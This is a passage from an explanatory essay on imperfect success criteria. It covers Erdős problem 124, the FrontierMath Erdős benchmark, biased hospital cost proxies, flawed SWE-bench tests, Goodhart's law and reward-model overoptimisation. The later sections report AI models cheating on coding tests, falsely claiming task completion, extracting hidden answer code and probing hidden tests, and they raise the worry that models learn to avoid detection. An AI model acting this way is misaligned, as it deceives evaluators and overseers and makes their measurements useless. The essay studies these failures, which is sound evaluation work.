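The original version is harder. Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, asked about sums that leave out the low powers, and *On certain positive integer sequences* states their conjecture for powers from any chosen exponent upwards. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of its terms equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The argument above relied on an unbroken range, so it can't start here. The harder version also requires that the bases have no common factor. If all the bases were even, every sum of their powers would be even without the 1s.

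Bloom answered Buzzard's question about two and a half hours later. Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős did ask, but in Bloom's view it was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem. Erdős had posed only the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

The gap was therefore in Erdős's wording. Buzzard had also suspected a fault in the Lean statement, but Bloom confirmed that it correctly translated at least one of Erdős's texts. A reviewer who only compared the Lean statement with those texts would have found nothing wrong.

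It's less clear what Erdős intended. Bloom speculated that he may have meant the harder version and written it down incorrectly. But Bloom found it strange that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. That omission is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked the argument. If so, Erdős may have meant what he wrote in 1997 and not noticed how easy it was. Aristotle's proof would then correctly answer the intended question, though it would still disappoint anyone who hoped for progress on a hard one.

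The Lean statements now distinguish the two versions. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credited Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier version and named no solver for the harder one, which was apparently still open.

A single ambiguous word can cause similar trouble. Another AI agent attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), it unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. One of the other three, problem 741, uses the word "density", which is roughly the share of whole numbers in a set. This share may keep rising and falling as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper density and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for density in the exact sense and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remained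 open.

### Choosing and checking 68 conjectures

Bloom had criticised using his website to measure progress in AI, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In September 2026 he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems. A system solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean.

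Bloom chose the conjectures from 652 open problems. He required that a solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He also wanted to avoid problems where solving one would immediately solve another. Adamczewski and Bloom admit the choice was subjective and favours Bloom's own interests. But the failure with problem 124 suggests that such judgement is useful, because no mechanical check could have shown Aristotle's users that the problem was easy.

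Some of the problems were not well-posed and could be read as several different questions. For these, Bloom picked the question he thought best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Another problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but "how many?" isn't a statement that one can prove or disprove, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each number. Proving any of them disproves the other two, so a single discovery could add three points out of 68 to a system's score.

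Of the 68 Lean statements, 50 came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most representative. Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that these may still contain errors because the team are not Lean experts, and that Epoch was looking for more expert reviewers. Bloom is very well placed to judge what a problem means, but a Lean expert may be better at noticing when a line of Lean means something slightly different.

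The check on the proofs is much stricter. A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the stored statement, leaves the definitions behind the statement unchanged, and adds no new assumptions. It then rechecks the whole proof from scratch, in case the AI system has tampered with its own copy of Lean. All of this is verification, and it could not have exposed the condition missing from problem 124, because Aristotle proved the easier version correctly and without cheating.

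Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean partly because of trouble with other kinds of test. The HorizonMath benchmark asks for exact formulas and accepts one if its value matches a known number to many decimal places. A formula can match without a proof that it is correct. A system could also write the known number into its answer, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such tricks. An earlier Epoch benchmark had a separate checking program for each open problem. In July 2026 Epoch removed two of the problems because their programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

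Requiring a Lean proof also causes false rejections. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A system that found a similar argument during the test might run out of money before it could write the argument in Lean. The test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians often value such results highly.

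Whether a rejection counts as false depends on the goal. In the first official run, each system had one attempt at each conjecture and a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but doing so cost $405, so the disproof didn't count. Excluding it was right for comparing models on equal budgets. If the goal is to learn more mathematics, a correct disproof of a conjecture that old is a success, and Epoch reported it separately.

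With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, including solutions by others. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, though he regards the explanations as placeholders until experts have studied the proofs properly. Such explanations also help with validation, because a proof that relies on a mistake in the statement tends to look odd when explained in ordinary words.

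### Health costs and health needs

In the Erdős problems, an expert can often see a mismatch by reading the statement, but other mismatches appear only in the data. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The goal was to help the patients with the greatest health needs, and the algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care in the coming year as a proxy for those needs.

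This is reasonable, since sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. The algorithm also worked as designed. It didn't use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Anyone who tested its predictions against more cost data would have found them satisfactory.

The researchers had records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital, so they could compare the scores with the patients' health. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. Poorer access to care is one likely reason, and lower trust in doctors may be another. Because of these lower costs, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and at that threshold Black patients had 4.8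 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Selecting patients by cost thus led to both kinds of error, excluding some very sick Black patients and including healthier White patients in their place. The researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next patient on each side was equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

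They then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the patients in the top 3% when the target was cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined costs with health, and tested it on the manufacturer's national data. Under the original target, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced that difference by 84%, to 7,758.

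A count of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and if Black patients had less access to care, the count could understate the difference. The researchers therefore also looked at measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. By these measures too, Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

### Code that passes its tests

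Software tests can reject good work and accept bad work in the same benchmark. SWE-bench gives an AI system the code of a real software project and a user's description of a problem, which the system has to fix by changing the code. The benchmark then runs tests, most of which come from the change that human developers made to fix the problem.

OpenAI knew in 2024 that some of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair, so it hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. It discarded more than two thirds, mostly because the descriptions were too vague or the tests might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed this review, and AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability for more than a year.

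In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, covering 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests require details that the description doesn't mention. In one task, for a program that checks Python code, the tests call a new function by the exact name the original developers gave it, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

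The percentage applies only to the tasks that OpenAI audited, and corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks may well have fewer tests that reject correct solutions, because models usually passed them. But OpenAI didn't audit them, so the 16% is a minimum. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro found false rejections too.

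In a small study in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the code by hand and judged that none of it was good enough to add to the projects without further work. The changes that passed had problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

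A larger study followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from three projects the maintainers worked on. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided all its results by 68%, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted figure would be 50%. The conclusion that half would not be merged already includes this adjustment.

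METR's result shows that passing the tests is weak evidence that a change is ready to merge. It doesn't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it.

If tests wrongly fail some solutions and wrongly pass others, the two errors might balance by luck and leave a model's overall score about right. But an accurate average doesn't help someone decide whether to merge a particular change.

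### Checks on a criterion

These cases support having experts review the precise statement before a machine starts work, as Buzzard asked and Bloom did. The review requires knowledge of both the goal and the formal language, which may have to come from different people. Reviewers should also compare the statement with its purpose, because comparing it with the written request would not have revealed the problem with Erdős 124. Review can still miss faults, since developers had reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI later found at least 82 faulty ones.

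Running the criterion on cases with known answers helps show whether it matches the goal. Suppose someone states the harder version of problem 124 but forgets to require that the bases have no common factor. Trying the even bases from 4 to 16 reveals the omission. The values of 1/(d − 1) add up to slightly more than 1, but no sum of even numbers is odd, so the statement is obviously false.

The known cases have to be varied. In SWE-bench, the developers' own fix always passes the tests because the tests were written to go with it, so testing that fix can't reveal that the tests require a particular function name. A second correct solution with a different name would reveal this by failing. Known bad cases are just as useful for finding false acceptances. For example, a tester could submit a change that gives the right output only for the inputs in the tests.

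A surprisingly easy solution is a reason to reread the problem statement. Problem 124 had been open for almost thirty years, but its solution takes a few lines. The solution also works for every positive whole number, although the question was only about sufficiently large ones. When a qualification turns out to be unnecessary, something else may be missing from the statement.

Such suspicions can be wrong. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, James Hanson pointed out that nobody can rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's last theorem. Some problems are easy but have had little attention, which was Bloom's view of problem 124. Astra disproved one of Bloom's 68 conjectures, number 74, in all six attempts, one of which cost only $47. Adamczewski and Bloom treat the result as genuine, and after a first look they thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments.

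The health study and METR's work both relied on a second measure. Such a measure should be likely to fail in different ways from the first. In the health study, records of illness showed that costs were the wrong target, which more data on costs could never have done, and blood tests guarded against gaps in the records. A second measure often takes too much time or money to apply to everything, as review by maintainers does, but people can apply it to a sample. The sample should include rejected candidates as well as accepted ones, since METR could not have found a false rejection by looking only at code that had passed.

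If the two measures disagree, the second may be wrong. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so when a maintainer rejects code that passes the tests, somebody may still need to read the code to find out why.

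## What does optimisation do to an imperfect criterion?

Suppose someone typing the dispatcher's table of distances into a computer enters 1.2 km for a link that is really 12 km. The depot and the ten addresses have 55 links between them, and a round trip uses 11 of these. Four out of five random routes therefore avoid the faulty link, and the table gives their lengths correctly, so someone who checks a few routes against a map may well miss the mistake. But a computer searching for the shortest route will very probably return one that uses the faulty link, because such routes look 10.8 km shorter than they are.

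Measures such as health costs and software tests can mislead people even when nobody is trying to score well on them. Optimisation, the search for whatever scores highest, makes this worse because it favours candidates whose scores are too high. Rare errors are especially dangerous because a spot check will probably miss them, while a large search can find them. If a criterion badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, someone who checks 100 candidates at random has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. A search through a million candidates will include about 100 overrated ones, and it will choose one of them if they have the highest scores.

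### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that the psychologist Donald Campbell had noted the problem before Goodhart.

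Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing the errors that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, which brings in some who are tall but play badly.
- Extremal: the relationship between score and goal changes when scores are extreme. An instrument may measure ordinary winds correctly but read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to damage.
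- Causal: someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks, but the pupils have learned nothing more.
- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant is just the error in any imperfect measure, while Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. This dispute is partly about terminology, but regressional errors do deserve separate treatment, because the simplest kind makes a search less useful without ever making it harmful.

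### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose that each candidate has a true value V, drawn from a standard normal distribution. This is the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the values lie between −1 and 1. The criterion adds an error X, drawn independently from the same distribution, and we see only the score:

S = V + X

We score 1,000 candidates and pick the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best candidate is worth about 3.2. The scores vary more than the values because the variances of V and X add up to 2, giving a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest score is therefore 1.41 × 3.24 on average, or about 4.6.

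V and X have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner is therefore worth only about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions, which for averages of 0 is

average V, given a score of s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the errors had three times the variance of the values, the winner would be worth only a quarter of its score.

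The winner's score of 4.6 overstates its expected value, but picking it was still right, because no other candidate has a higher expected value and a random one is worth 0 on average. Someone who knows both variances can correct the estimate by halving every score, which brings the winner's down to 2.3. Halving leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the same candidate still wins. Searching further does find better candidates, since the top scorer among a million is worth about 3.4 on average.

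### When very large errors are less rare

These reassuring results depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. An error above 10 has a probability of less than one in 10²². Some distributions have heavy tails, so the probability of a value falls much more slowly as the value becomes more extreme.

Suppose that errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the probability of an error larger than x in size is 1/x² for any x above 1. One error in 100 is then larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. If the true values are still normal, the averages are as follows:

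| Candidates | Value of the best available | Value of the winner, normal errors | Value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0.004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates typically scores about 27, nearly all of it error. An excellent candidate with a true value of 3 loses to a mediocre one whose error is 27. The top scorer among ten candidates has a higher true value than the top scorer among a million, because the larger search finds larger errors.

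*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a measure's errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the benefit of selection disappears as the threshold rises, because the average true value of the candidates above it approaches the average of all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, the measure and the true values become negatively correlated among the top scores.

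Which case applies is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which AI companies use to train language models. A reward model is a program trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. This suggests that its errors have light tails too, but a sample of that size contains few extreme cases. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true values, and Kwa and colleagues admit that this seems false in practice.

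### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

In 2016, an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the course. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a criterion in a way that defeats its purpose.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never lead to this. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

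J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. Any gain in proxy reward is at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1, so a higher proxy reward never leaves the owner worse off.

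That proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable, because it can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, cleaning only the attic, on one day in ten, has a proxy value of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1, while cleaning only the kitchen every day has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, except a useless one that gives all policies the same reward. The idea is easiest to see with a robot that can choose its policy by tossing a biased coin at the start. A useful proxy that is not hackable must share a best policy and a worst policy with the true reward. If the robot follows the best policy with some probability and the worst policy otherwise, both rewards rise steadily as that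 probability rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose another policy has the same true reward as a mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a 50% mixture. A 40% mixture then has a higher true reward and a lower proxy reward than this policy, so the proxy is hackable. For the proxy to be unhackable, every policy must match the same mixture on both measures, so the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

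The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. But if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a safe and useful proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, such as the reward for the attic and the bedroom.

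A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, but a search may never encounter that pair, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy that rewards washing dishes counts as hackable because a robot might solve climate change while neglecting the dishes, though no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash up. They also cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

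*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. By this definition, a cleaning robot that could have done better is not reward hacking as long as it leaves the house no dirtier than the base policy would.

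### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, either by generating n answers and picking the one with the highest proxy score, or by using reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn higher proxy scores.

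They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so it is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

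Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. α describes the early rise, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level when d is 4, or the best of about 24 million answers, even though the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

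The team based the best-of-n formula on results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold rewards and a weaker decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

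Normally distributed errors alone could not have made the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal errors. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues also noted that their gold model replaced human judges, so the experiment did not measure any difference between what judges choose and what people really want.

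Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of other environments, optimising an imperfect criterion past a critical point often lowers true performance.

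Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates with a perfect criterion gains 3.24 standard deviations, close to the limit of 3.44. This explains why the reward initially grows like √K in Gao's curves.

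They also prove that M comparisons can support a gain of at most roughly σ√(2 log M), so adding data raises this limit only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √(log M) by only 40%. In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) labelled the answers. The best gold reward that each proxy could achieve rose nearly linearly with √(log M).

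The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the close fit suggests. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in log M fitted about equally well, though the square root fitted the larger ones better. The theory also explains the rise and the limit better than the fall. In Aouad and colleagues' model, further optimising a proxy that makes the best use of the data never lowers the true reward. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues found therefore requires a proxy that has learned something false.

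### Models that cheat on tests

A reward model's errors are accidental, but an AI agent that writes and runs code can look for faults in the test used to judge its work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the developers' documents for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

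Impossible tasks are useful for this purpose because any solution that passes must be a false acceptance. But they are a poor guide to how often the models cheat on tasks they can solve, and according to Bowkis and colleagues such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks become harder. Cheating on a test is also different from lying about the result, so the two figures don't show which model is more honest.

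Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

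| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule. This may underestimate what GPT-5.6 could have done honestly, since it may have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

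METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which counts against the highest figure. It also warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

### Stopping early

If the true reward rises and then falls, developers can stop optimising near the peak. They often do something similar by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and didn't raise the reward available at a given distance from the original model.

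The peak in true reward is hard to locate because the proxy score keeps rising after it. Finding it requires some measurement of the true reward, such as human judgements of a sample at regular intervals. Aouad and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Someone with 500 times as many comparisons could then choose from roughly 500 times as many answers.

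A limit on KL divergence may not help if errors in the score have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing its original behaviour, by very rarely producing an answer that is scored far too high. For example, one answer in a million with a score of 10 million raises the average by about 10.

Another way to hold back is to pick at random from the candidates with high scores instead of taking the highest. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, a random pick from the top tenth is worth about 0.8 on average, while the winner among 1,000 is worth 0.12. Picking at random also limits the risk of rare disasters. If one candidate in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw, a random pick from the top tenth has it with a probability of at most one in 1,000, even if the flaw always earns a high score. But with normal errors the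 random pick is worth only 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the winner, so the precaution loses about half the value when the criterion is reasonably good.

### Combining measures

Averaging several measures helps if their errors are independent. In the example of 1,000 candidates, using two measures, each with its own normal error, raises the winner's average value from 2.3 to 2.6. Using four raises it to 2.9, close to the best candidate's 3.2.

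Averaging works less well when errors are heavy-tailed, because an error of 50 in one of two measures still adds 25 to the average. Judging each candidate by its lower score is safer. With the heavy-tailed errors above, about 1 in 200 candidates has an error above +10 on a given measure, but only 1 in 40,000 has one on both. But a large negative error on either measure is then enough to eliminate a good candidate.

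Neither method helps if the measures make the same mistakes. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may both have learned to score long answers higher, and a search that exploits this will find answers that score well on both. Jacob Eisenstein and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Keeping a hidden test

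One can save a second measure for checking the winner instead of using it to choose the winner. In the example with normal errors, the winner's first score was 4.6 on average. A second measure with an independent error would give it 2.3 on average, which is its true average value. The second score may still be off for any particular candidate, but the search hasn't favoured errors that make it too high.

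This lasts only as long as the hidden test plays no part in the selection. If a team rejects a winner because of its hidden score, searches again, and repeats this until a candidate passes, the team is also selecting for errors in the hidden test, even if the machine never sees that test.

A capable agent may also find out what the test contains. GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about one task's hidden tests. To prevent this, the test has to run where the agent's code cannot reach it, and the agent can be told very little about the results, which also leaves it with less information about what to improve.

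### Repairing the criterion

When people discover that a search has exploited a fault in the criterion, they can correct the fault and search again. This worked for the definition of secrecy, where cryptographers had years to find counterexamples. An optimiser finds counterexamples much faster, but somebody has to recognise them.

Correcting one known fault may not solve the wider problem. Language models often learn to write long answers because judges tend to prefer them, so some developers penalise length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that penalising length didn't stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

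A more general repair is to collect new comparisons of the answers that the language model now gives, and to train a new reward model on them. The new proxy has then seen the unusual answers that the previous one misjudged. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divide the same total amount of reinforcement learning into k such rounds, the final gold reward increases by

β × d × log k.

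Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The calculation relies on the untested assumptions that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also leaves regressional errors unchanged.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This rules out reward hacking in the less strict sense used in *Correlated Proxies*. The policy may still be far from optimal, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

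A fault can be repaired only if someone notices it. If reviewers remove every error they can recognise, the remaining errors are the ones they can't. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI system to win human approval has this effect on its mistakes. METR had a similar worry about cheating. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

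## What becomes of goals for which no test can be written?

For some goals, people have no criterion to repair. Nobody has written a test that a machine could use to tell whether a novel is moving, or whether a particular customer will like an engagement ring. Many AI researchers expect such goals to be automated last, because machines improve fastest on tasks where their attempts can be scored.

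### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claimed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he meant that a task has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
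3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The test can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects much more of a test than McCarthy did, because a computer has to run it millions of times and learn from the results. Factoring large numbers lacks the fifth property and remains hard, even though the factors are easy to check.

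Goals can fall short of this list in different ways. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who named planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel as hard to verify. Everyone will agree on whether a spacecraft has reached Mars, but they will find out only once, years after the plan, whereas people can read a novel in a few hours and never agree on whether it is good. Wei's own example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test on a population. Clinical medicine and social science often have this problem, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes them as lacking cheap, clear evaluators with little noise.

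Preparation can make a task much easier to check. Anyone with the answer key can mark a competition maths problem, and a thorough set of tests can quickly check a program that would be tedious to read. Whether a task is verifiable therefore depends partly on whether somebody has done this preparation yet. Minsky thought it might take most of the intellectual effort.

### Training with an answer key

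Wei's claim is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this method to DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, two language-model projects from 2024.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two of them are right. A short program compares each final answer with the key and awards 1 or 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. A common version of RLVR then adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these rare rewards as the main difficulty of the method. The review adds that even where a program can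 check the output, the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

The model needs the answer key only during training. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim describes RLVR as a search for a policy that solves the training problems, in the hope that it will also solve new ones for which nobody has a key. The person who poses a new problem may have no way to check the model's answer.

The checking programs also make mistakes. For example, a crude one might reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how to correct for this if one knows how often it happens. If ρ₀ is the rate of false acceptances among wrong answers, ρ₁ is the rate of false rejections among right ones, and r is the checker's verdict of 1 or 0, the following reward is correct on average:

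corrected reward = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a pass earns 1.29 and a fail earns −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time and earns 1 on average, while a wrong answer passes 10% of the time and earns 0 on average. The correction treats the errors as random. If a model starts producing a kind of wrong answer that always passes, false acceptances become more frequent as it learns, and the old correction no longer works.

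### AlphaEvolve

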